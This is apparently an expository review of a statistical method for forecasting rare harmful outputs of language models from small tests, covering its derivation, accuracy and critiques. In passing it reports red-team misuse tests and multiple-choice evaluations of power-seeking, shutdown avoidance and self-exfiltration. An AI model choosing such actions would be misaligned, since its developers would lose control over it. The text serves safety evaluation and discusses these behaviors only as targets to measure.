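The one-pass measurements are harder to use on models that reason in writing before they answer. A single pass gives the probability of an answer after one chain of reasoning, while the elicitation probability averages over all the chains the model might write. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, avoided the problem by turning reasoning off when they computed their scores. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their sampling method to such models but did not test the extension.

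### Three kinds of risk

Let Q_p(n) be the one-in-n quantile of the elicitation probability, so that

P(p(x) ≥ Q_p(n)) = 1/n.

Jones and colleagues use this quantile to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries x₁, …, xₙ:

max(p(x₁), …, p(xₙ)).

Their forecast for the maximum is the quantile Q_p(n). The quantile is a fixed number while the maximum is random, so even a perfect estimate of the quantile will usually differ somewhat from the maximum.

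The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

P(p(x) > τ).

With τ = 0.5, for example, the frequency counts only queries that produce the behavior more often than not. The forecast frequency is 1/n′, where n′ is the number at which Q_p(n′) equals τ. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) had already estimated a similar quantity for small models that always choose their most probable output. For such a model, each input either produces the output or doesn't, so the only randomness is in the choice of input.

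The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁))·(1 − p(x₂))·…·(1 − p(xₙ)).

The forecast depends on ordinary queries as well as extreme ones. Jones and colleagues simulate deployment by drawing an elicitation probability for each query, which is the chance that the query produces the behavior being tested. They take most draws from the measured values and the riskiest 1/m of them from the extrapolated tail.

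The three quantities can differ widely. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63%, but the worst-query risk is one in a million, and nobody could produce the behavior on demand. If instead one query has a probability of 90% and all the others have zero, both risks are 90%, and anyone who finds that query can usually get the behavior by sending it again.

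### From scores to a straight line

Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, and they spread over many orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one to an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to scores of −2.22, −1.53 and 4.60. The method assumes that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail.

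A Gumbel tail makes the logarithm of the survival function linear in the score. Let S(ψ) be the probability that a random query scores above ψ. The largest of n scores stays below ψ with probability of about exp(−n·S(ψ)). If the maximum has a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, this probability also equals exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)). Setting the two exponents equal and taking logarithms gives

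log S(ψ) = −(ψ − μ)/β − log n,

a straight line in ψ with slope −1/β. With a for the slope and b for the intercept, the line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

The fit takes four steps.

1. Compute the elicitation score of every query in the evaluation set, and keep the ten highest.
2. Estimate the survival function at the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a and b by ordinary least squares, with the score as the predictor and the logarithm of the survival function as the outcome.
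4. Set the survival function to 1/n and solve for the score.

Jones and colleagues do not give the formula in step 2, so Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from the points in one of the plots. For an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the ten points run from about the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level. The line is therefore fitted to points that span only a factor of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a million queries extends it by a further factor of 1,000.

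Step 4 starts from −log n = aQ + b, where Q is the forecast score, so

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b in place of +b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version. Undoing the double logarithm then gives the forecast probability Q_p(n) = exp(−e^(−Q)), or equivalently

−log Q_p(n) = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log Q_p(n) falls as a power of n. This is the scaling law that Jones and colleagues report.

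When the maxima tend toward a Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly straight over short stretches, but its slope can change over longer ones. The limit theorem therefore doesn't support the claim by Jones and colleagues that the line holds whenever the maxima have a Gumbel limit. Schwarzer and Niekum list normal and lognormal tails among those that break the assumption, although both have Gumbel limits. For normal samples, the slope is about −3.4 at the one-in-1,000 level and about −5 at the one-in-a-million level, which is why extending the line from the first level overshot in the earlier example.

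Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the drop can't be predicted from measurements taken above it.

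### A forecast worked out by hand

Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Then −log p is 9.21 for the first probability and 6.91 for the second, which is 0.75 times as large. Under the power law, every further tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.75 again.

| Queries n | −log p | Elicitation score | One-in-n elicitation probability |
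|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The line through the two measured points has a ≈ −8.00 and b ≈ −22.4. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give a one-in-100 level of 97%, but the measured value is 0.01%. The error is probably only in the printed equation, because forecasts made with it would have been wrong even for the queries used in the fit.

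The same line gives the behavior frequency. For a threshold of 5%, the score is −1.10, and exp(aψ + b) is about one in 800,000 queries. For a threshold of 50%, the frequency is about one in 100 billion.

The aggregate risk rises much sooner. Suppose for simplicity that the line describes all queries, not only the riskiest. The average elicitation probability is then about 7.7 in a million, so the chance of at least one failure is 7% for 10,000 queries and 54% for 100,000, even though the riskiest of those 100,000 queries typically fails only about 2% of the time.

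Even if the line were exact, the worst query's elicitation probability would vary between deployments. In 90% of deployments with a million queries, it would fall between 3.5% and 13%.

### Why expect a Gumbel tail?

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem allows three families of limits, so choosing the Gumbel family requires a further argument. Jones and colleagues draw an analogy with the scaling laws of training. As developers train language models with more data or computation, the average loss on new text tends to fall as a power law. The loss on a piece of text is −log of the probability that the model gives it. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimization, they reason, so −log p for that query might fall as a power law in n:

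−log(−log max p) ≈ A·log n + B, with A positive.

The highest score would then grow in proportion to log n, just as the maximum of exponential samples does.

The analogy with training laws is a weak argument. Each training step changes the model and builds on earlier steps, whereas random queries are independent of one another and leave the model unchanged. The training laws also describe averages over many texts, but the worst-query risk depends on a single extreme query. Jones and colleagues offer the analogy only as intuition, and the method's main support is its record of forecasts.

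Taken literally, the analogy would suggest a different curve. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits power laws to the part of the loss above a constant, called the irreducible loss. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss likewise converges to the entropy rate of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect model. If −log p for the riskiest query also leveled off above zero, the elicitation probability would level off below 1. But the constant in training reflects the unpredictability of the data, and a fixed target sentence is not unpredictable in that sense. The analogy therefore leaves open whether the elicitation probability has such a ceiling.

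Research on repeated attempts suggests looking at the mix of easy and hard queries instead. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) studied what happens when a model makes k attempts at each problem in a set. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially, but −log of the average success rate over the set often falls only as a power law, k^(−b). The paper proves that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of single-attempt success probabilities p across problems behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The power law thus comes from how many very hard problems the set contains. In a jailbreaking test, Llama 3 8B had no such tail of very low success probabilities and did not follow a power law.

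Their theorem does not carry over directly to the Gumbel-tail method, because it concerns the lowest probabilities and the method concerns the highest. But the scaling law of Jones and colleagues may have a similar origin. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that it may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, which also suggests that the tail depends on who or what writes the queries. A slope fitted to one source of queries may therefore not hold for another.

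### The built-in ceiling at p = 1

A Gumbel tail for the score has a consequence that Jones and colleagues do not discuss, and the derivation here is an addition to their argument. A score exceeds ψ exactly when −log p is below e^(−ψ). Writing t for e^(−ψ) turns the fitted line into

P(−log p < t) = e^b·t^|a|, for small t.

So the probability that log p exceeds a given level shrinks as a power of that level's distance from zero, which is the defining property of a reverse Weibull tail. The tail's right endpoint is zero and its index is −1/|a|, or about −0.125 in the worked example. Assuming a Gumbel tail for the score is therefore the same as assuming a reverse Weibull tail for log p with its endpoint at zero.

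An endpoint of zero for log p means an elicitation probability of 1. CLEVER fits the same family but estimates the endpoint from the data, while the Gumbel-tail method fixes it in advance. The forecast therefore approaches 1 as n grows, whatever the ten highest scores are, and those scores determine only how fast it rises.

This assumption would fail if even the riskiest query's probability of producing the target output were capped below 1. Such a ceiling is especially plausible when the target is one fixed sentence, since even a fully compliant model would divide its probability among many wordings. Jones and colleagues also removed every query that contained the keyword, so a query could not simply dictate the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues could fit most of their distributions of success probabilities well only by allowing a maximum below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1. But their data covered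 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and a much larger set might include some with far higher probabilities.

A short test can hardly reveal whether p levels off. The table extends the worked example along three curves that pass exactly through its two measured points. The first is the Gumbel-tail forecast. The second levels off at 10%, because the part of −log p above log 10 shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n. The third is a straight line fitted to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which also turn a probability into a number with no upper limit.

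| Queries n | Gumbel-tail forecast | Curve with a ceiling of 10% | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.46% | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29% | 6.7% | 99.9% |

If the true curve has the ceiling, the Gumbel-tail forecast is about twice the true value at a million queries and more than four times the true value at a billion. It would also put about one query in 120 million above an elicitation probability of 20%, a level that no query would reach. The forecast can also be too low, which is usually the more dangerous mistake. If the true tail is straight in the log-odds, the forecast for a million queries is too low by a factor of nine.

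## How accurate were the language-model forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on simulated deployments small enough to measure in full. For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each of the 19 hazardous topics described earlier. The researchers then measured the queries' elicitation probabilities on four Claude models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each.

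They split each pool of queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, with no overlap. A pool of 100,000 provides nine such pairs when the deployment set has 10,000 queries, but only one when it has 50,000 or more. At those larger sizes, each setting therefore has at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of topic and model, and the forecasts for different sizes reuse the same queries.

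A log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores in the evaluation set and calculates the expected maximum of n draws from it. This baseline extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. If the two were equally accurate, there would be little reason to model the tail separately.

### Worst-query risk

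The main measure of accuracy was the log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the measured value. For worst-query risk, using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, the Gumbel-tail method had an average log error of 1.7, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. An error of 1.7 means the forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about 50. If the riskiest query had an elicitation probability of one in a million, a forecast with that error would be either one in 20,000 or one in 50 million.

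Most forecasts were more accurate than the average error suggests, but some were far worse. Jones and colleagues report that 72% were within a factor of ten of the measured value, a log error of at most 1. Since the overall average log error was 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500.

Larger evaluation sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. The table averages the published errors over all nine deployment sizes.

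| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail log error | As a factor | Log-normal log error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 105 | 2.41 | 256 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50 | 2.40 | 250 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 43 | 2.35 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22 | 2.33 | 212 |

Jones and colleagues suggest that the forecasts improved with 1,000 evaluation queries because the ten highest scores were then the top 1% of the set. With 100 queries they are the top 10%, which hardly counts as a tail. The larger set also shortens the extrapolation by a factor of ten.

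The paper's best-known figure is higher than the 72%. In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The paper's list of evaluation sizes does not include 900, and 90,000 is an unusually favorable deployment size. With 100 evaluation queries, the log error was 1.87 for 80,000 deployment queries but 1.33 for 90,000. Ten thousand extra queries should barely change the maximum, so the two errors were probably measured on different topics. Some topics may have had fewer than 90,000 queries left after the researchers removed those containing the keyword.

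The paper also says that both methods get worse as deployments grow, but its table shows this clearly only for the baseline. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method's error was 1.29 for 10,000 deployment queries, 1.46 for 70,000 and 1.21 for 90,000.

The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of mistake. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the one-in-n quantile, which the largest of n samples exceeds about 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of that quantile would be too low in about 63% of tests. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased because they expect an unbiased method to underestimate half the time. Compared with 63% instead of 50%, the Gumbel-tail method's 34% rate suggests a stronger tendency to overestimate.

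### Behavior frequency and aggregate risk

The fixed sentences' probabilities were too low to cross any interesting threshold, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of a single keyword for behavior frequency instead. They set thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 and drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic. They made forecasts only when fewer than one in m queries crossed the threshold, where m is the size of the evaluation set.

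With 100 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were off by a factor of about seven (a log error of 0.84). With 1,000 queries, they were off by a factor of about six (0.76). The baseline's error rose from a factor of 2,000 (3.3) to 11,000 (4.0). The test cases change with the number of queries, because a larger evaluation set restricts the test to rarer behaviors.

Averaging the forecasts on a log scale across all the evaluation sets cut the Gumbel-tail error to 0.38, so about half of the error in a single forecast came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. A real tester has only one evaluation set and can't reduce the error this way.

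The gap between the two methods is huge, but it mostly shows how poor the baseline is. For m = 1,000, every behavior in the test had a frequency below 1 in 1,000, and the lowest nonzero frequency that a pool of 100,000 queries can show is 1 in 100,000. Always guessing 1 in 10,000, without looking at the data, would therefore never be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the true frequencies were evenly distributed on a log scale, this guess would have an average log error of 0.5, which is better than 0.76. It would be unreliable in a real deployment, where the possible frequencies cover a much wider range. But Jones and colleagues did not include such a guess for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much skill an error of 0.76 represents.

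For aggregate risk, the researchers returned to the fixed sentences. They simulated ten deployments per setting, with sizes from 10,000 to 500,000 queries, by drawing from the pool with replacement. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average log error was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the baseline. (The detailed table's caption calls these absolute errors, but probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so they must be log errors.) The Gumbel-tail error rose only from 1.14 to 1.36 as the deployments grew.

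The deployments of 200,000 and 500,000 queries are a weaker test than their size suggests, because they repeat queries from a pool of 100,000. A real deployment of 500,000 would probably include a few queries riskier than any in the pool. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their measured aggregate risk slightly too low. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

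### Sampling real responses

For the repeated-sampling test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated queries with two sets of instructions. One set made the task harder by requiring each query to include the harmful question itself. After a quick screen, they kept only the topics where every query had an elicitation probability below 0.5, because a developer would not need to forecast a failure that was already obvious.

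The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, a factor of 1.5. The average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix, for what appears to be the same test. The appendix also includes a baseline that the other misuse tests lack, which assumes no increase and uses the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast. This baseline had an absolute error of 0.29 and a log error of 0.47, so extrapolating clearly improved accuracy here.

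The log error of 0.17 is not comparable to the 1.7 for fixed sentences, because the same mistake in the fitted line causes a much larger log error when probabilities are tiny. Suppose that −log p for the riskiest query falls by 44% when the number of queries grows a hundredfold, as in the earlier worked example. A fit to ten points can easily misestimate this rate of decline by 30%. The table shows the effect of a fitted rate that is 30% too low.

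| Highest probability in the evaluation set | True value with 100 times as many queries | Forecast | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 39 |
| 10% | 27% | 21% | 1.3 |

The large errors for fixed sentences may matter less than they seem, because a developer would act much the same on a probability of 10⁻⁹ as on one of 10⁻¹¹. The errors for sampled responses are small partly because probabilities near 1 leave little room for large errors.

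Jones and colleagues examined cases where the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in deployment, which are the failures a developer most wants to foresee. The forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of them. They don't report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when the highest probability in deployment did not. That number matters for a method that tends to overestimate, because a method that always predicted failure would catch every case.

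This experiment was also small, with 10,000 queries per setting and deployment sets of 1,000 to 10,000 queries. However, a pool of 10,000 is too small to provide both a deployment set of 10,000 and a separate evaluation set. The log error for behavior frequency was 0.76, similar to the keyword results. The log-normal baseline could not be fitted because too many queries had never produced the keyword.

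### Misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. With the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they wrote 107 multiple-choice questions, of which 41 were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation (avoiding shutdown) and 33 about self-exfiltration (a model copying its weights or other important information outside its developer's control). Each question offered one misaligned action and one acceptable one.

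The researchers generated about 99,000 system prompts, 35 for each combination of 21 fields of work, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples. They then studied how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned action under the riskiest of these prompts. The same model also wrote the system prompts and the questions.

| Worst-query forecasts | Absolute error, Gumbel-tail | Absolute error, log-normal | Log error, Gumbel-tail | Log error, log-normal |
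|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single questions | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Single questions with no probability above 0.5 in the evaluation set | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Scores over ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The summary for general readers gives average errors of 0.05 for the extreme-value method and 0.12 for the baseline, and describes the first as 2.5 times lower. These averages include questions on which the model already preferred the misaligned answer during the evaluation, which left less to forecast. On the other questions, the baseline's absolute error was only 1.3 times that of the extreme-value method. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one score, the baseline's absolute error was slightly smaller.

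As in the misuse tests, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were usually too high. They underestimated the risk about 24% of the time on single questions.

The forecasts of behavior frequency were weaker. The task was to predict how many system prompts would push the model's probability of choosing the misaligned action above 0.5, given an evaluation set in which none did. The Gumbel-tail method's average log error was 1.05, a factor of 11, while the baseline's was 4.1. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 system prompts barely changed the method's error, from 1.05 to 1.03. With 1,000 prompts, always guessing "1 in 10,000" would probably have done about as well.

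Jones and colleagues caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations. For example, a model that picks "resist the shutdown" from two options might not resist a shutdown while carrying out a task.

### Choosing between two attackers

The last experiment used the forecasts to decide how a red team should spend a fixed budget. A red team is a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave. It can generate queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query in the experiment. The team tries a few hundred queries from each model and must then decide which would find the riskier query if it got the whole budget. At a price ratio of 10, a budget that buys 50,000 Haiku queries buys 5,000 Sonnet queries.

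Forecasts can help here because a worse attacker may outperform a better one if it makes many more attempts. In one example, Sonnet's queries were riskier than Haiku's and their risk grew faster with the number of attempts, but the method correctly predicted that ten times as many Haiku queries would do better.

Overall, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The summary includes only the 79% figure, and neither version includes the number of comparisons behind it.

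The paper reports 223 settings, but the sizes and prices it lists allow only 123 under its own rules, so the count is either a misprint or includes something else. The settings also share queries, so the nine-point gain over the majority choice is less certain than it would be with 223 independent comparisons.

### From 90,000 queries to billions

Jones and colleagues motivate the method with models that answer billions of queries a day, but their largest deployment set had 90,000 distinct queries. They tested forecasts over increases in the number of queries of at most about three orders of magnitude, explaining that checking a forecast for a billion queries would require generating and measuring a billion queries. They expect the method to work at that scale because it needs only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot.

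The results up to 90,000 queries don't show that forecasts to a billion would be as accurate. A forecast from 1,000 queries to 90,000 extends the fitted line over a 90-fold increase, while one from 1,000 to a billion extends it over a million-fold increase. In the red-teaming test, the method tended to overestimate the risk, and did so more as forecasts became longer. Nobody knows whether this trend continues, levels off or reverses beyond 90,000 queries.

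Underestimates could be worse than overestimates, because no fit can detect a rare mechanism that is missing from the sample. A dangerous style of request that makes up one query in 10 million would appear about 100 times in a billion queries, but a deployment set of 90,000 would have less than a 1% chance of containing it. Even many successful forecasts at the smaller scale would provide almost no evidence about such requests.

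Real traffic is more likely to contain such surprises than the queries in these experiments. Within each topic, all queries came from one model following one set of instructions (two in the sampling test), and the evaluation and deployment sets were random samples from the same pool that differed only in size. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of scale, but it also gives the method nearly ideal conditions, because a smooth tail is more plausible for queries from one source than for queries from millions of people with different aims.

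The tests also measured stand-ins for harm, such as one exact sentence or keyword. An accurate forecast of how often a model produces these is a poor guide to how often it gives usable help in other words. Among the misuse tests, only the sampling test on Claude 3.5 Haiku allowed for different wordings, and it used a keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions.

Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep forecasting after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities seen so far to estimate how much longer the deployment will stay low-risk. Each forecast would then need to extend only slightly beyond the data, and the data would come from real queries. They did not test this approach.

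### Replications and use by developers

Searches in December 2026 found no replication of these experiments, which may be partly because the main test involves hazardous materials. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that repeating it would require releasing material that could be misused, so they built a harmless substitute in which users try to extract a password. Their work is also the closest to an independent test of the forecasts, which were too low for all eleven open models they tested on real user prompts.

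The searches also found no system card or risk report in which Anthropic or another developer applied the Gumbel-tail method to a model from 2025 or 2026. A developer may still use it internally or mention it somewhere in a long document. All the forecasts that Jones and colleagues published are for models from 2024.

OpenAI has published forecasts for newer models, but with a different method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader counted several kinds of misbehavior in these responses, and the researchers used the frequency of each kind as its forecast. OpenAI says it has begun using this method in its pre-release safety reviews.

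Unlike Jones and colleagues, Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with what happened after release. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior called calculator hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently.

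This method counts failures without extrapolating, so it cannot detect very rare ones. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%, which matches the 3/m bound for 100,000 trials without a failure. A behavior just below that threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion responses.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) cite both this limitation and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, but they sampled rare events directly. They tested 10 open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looking for prompts that trigger extremely long responses. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

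## What makes the extrapolated line miss, and can a model be trained to fit it?

The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the ten highest elicitation scores in a test and extrapolates it far beyond them. Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind this extrapolation. The first is that the logarithm of the survival function stays linear in the score up to the worst deployment query. The second is that the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that will produce the highest deployment scores. Either assumption can fail even when the ten fitted points lie exactly on a line.

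### Three sources of error

The errors are easiest to see on a plot of score against depth. The depth of a score is y = −log S, where S is the survival function, the fraction of queries that score higher. One query in e^y reaches depth y, so the one-in-1,000 level has a depth of 6.9 and the one-in-a-million level a depth of 13.8. The first assumption is that q(y), the score at depth y, is a straight line beyond the fitted points.

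For m evaluation queries and n deployment queries, Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into three terms:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ T + C − G.

T comes from the random positions of the fitted scores, C from the curvature of q, and G from a rare kind of query missing from the evaluation set. A positive total means the forecast is too high. There is also a remainder, which becomes negligible as m grows if the tail is exponential or lognormal, but not if it is a power law or has a right endpoint.

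The rank term T would exist even if q were perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 scores has an average depth of about 7.5, and in a particular test its depth could easily be 6.5 or 9, but the fit places it at a fixed depth. The resulting error is T = q′(log m)·ξ, where q′(log m) is the slope of q at the edge of the evaluation set and ξ is a random number. For large m, the distribution of ξ depends only on the number of fitted points and the ratio n/m, so it is the same for every model.

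With ten fitted points, ξ is positive on average. As a result, the average forecast for an exponential tail equals the expected worst score of a deployment larger than the real one by the factor in the table's last column. The last row extends the published formula, 0.318·log(n/m) + 0.061, to a million-fold extrapolation.

| n/m | Average of ξ | Equivalent increase in deployment size |
|---|---|---|
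| 2 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 86 |

This is a likely reason why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

The scatter is larger than the bias, so the bias does not make the method safe. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, ξ averages 1.0 but has a standard deviation of about 3. An error of three units is equivalent to misjudging the deployment size by a factor of 20, in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn against treating the bias as a safety margin, since its size depends on the number of fitted points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail.

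### Plotting positions

To fit the line, a tester has to assign each of the ten scores a survival probability, called its plotting position. The Gumbel-tail method gives the i-th highest of m scores the value i/(m + 1). Statisticians call this the Weibull position, though it is unrelated to the reverse Weibull distribution.

The survival probability of the i-th highest of m scores averages exactly i/(m + 1). But the line uses the logarithm of that probability, and the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. Hazen's formula instead estimates the probability as (i − 0.5)/m, and Gringorten's as (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12).

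| Rank i | True average depth | Weibull | Hazen | Gringorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 7.49 |
| 2 | 6.49 | 6.22 | 6.50 | 6.46 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 4.61 | 4.66 | 4.65 |

The Weibull positions put the highest score 0.58 too shallow but the tenth-highest only 0.05 too shallow. This makes the ten points look closer together in depth than they are, so the fitted line rises too fast.

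Engineers have argued about these formulas for decades. *Plotting positions close to the exact unbiased solution* (2014) notes that MATLAB uses Hazen's formula by default, while Makkonen maintains that i/(m + 1) is the only correct one for any distribution. They disagree partly about which average a formula should get right.

Two other choices affect the bias. The method fits log survival as a function of the score and then solves for the score, which makes the score rise more steeply with depth than fitting the score as a function of depth would. It also evaluates the line at depth log n, although the highest of n scores is on average 0.58 deeper. For 44 evaluation and 891 deployment queries, the plotting positions add 1.08 to the average of ξ, the direction of the regression adds 0.50, and evaluating the line at log n subtracts 0.58, for a total of 1.00.

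Switching to Gringorten's positions changes this total to −0.18. If the tail is exponential, a tester can remove the bias completely by fitting scores to their true average depths and reading the line at the average depth of the deployment maximum. Most of the scatter remains, because the mean square of ξ falls only from 10.4 to 6.9. Schwarzer and Niekum show that no forecast that shifts and scales with the ten highest scores can get it below 5.1.

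### Tails that bend

The curvature term C depends on how q bends at the edge of the evaluation set. In a tail lighter than exponential, such as a normal one, scores rise more and more slowly with depth, so a straight line is too high. In a tail heavier than exponential, such as a lognormal one, scores rise faster and faster, so the line is too low. The sign of C therefore depends on the model and the queries, and training can change it.

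C reflects only the bend near the fitted points. If only the deployment set comes close to a ceiling, the forecast will also be too high, but that effect is part of the remainder.

### A kind of query the test never contained

The occupancy term G is zero or positive, so it can only lower the forecast relative to the true maximum. It arises when the deployment set contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks.

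Recall the worked forecast, in which a test of 1,000 queries gave a worst-query risk of 5.4% for a million. Suppose now that one query in 100,000 is of a different kind, perhaps written in an unusual cipher, and produces the behavior 60% of the time. The chance that the test contains no such query is

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 99.0%,

and the chance that the deployment contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

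The tester will almost certainly forecast about 5.4% when the true worst-query risk is at least 60%. At this length of extrapolation, the upward bias of the rank term would raise a typical forecast to only about 13%. In units of the tail's slope, T averages +2.3, while G is about 13.

A larger test helps only once it is nearly as large as the deployment:

| Evaluation queries | Expected number of dangerous queries | Chance of none |
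|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

With 100,000 queries, the forecast depends heavily on luck, because one or two dangerous queries among the ten highest scores can change the slope of the line. A test would need well over a million queries for all ten scores to reliably come from dangerous queries, and a test that large would make extrapolation unnecessary.

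Statisticians have a way to estimate how much probability belongs to kinds that a sample missed. The Good–Turing estimate of this missing mass is the fraction of samples whose kind appears exactly once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for it: with probability 1 − γ, the error after N samples is at most

1/N + 2.42·√(log(4/γ)/N).

For 1,000 queries and 95% confidence, this is 16 percentage points, while the dangerous kind of query in the example makes up 0.001% of queries. The guarantee is loose, but even a tighter one could not rule out an unseen kind of query that makes up less than 3/m of the total, which is 0.3% here.

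Two recent papers adapt the idea to deployment. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also counts kinds that appear too seldom in the sample for a tester to trust the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives a bound that stays valid when the tester looks at the results before deciding whether to continue testing. Both require someone to sort queries into kinds, and estimating how common the unseen kinds are doesn't tell the tester how dangerous they are.

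### Forecasts on real user prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 distinct English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt using the probability that the model's reply would begin with a word from a blocklist of offensive terms. They evaluated six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models without fine-tuning them, and made 200 random draws for each combination of evaluation and deployment sizes.

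With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. The table gives the factor by which it was too low at each model's worst size.

| Model | Parameters | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 46 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 26 |
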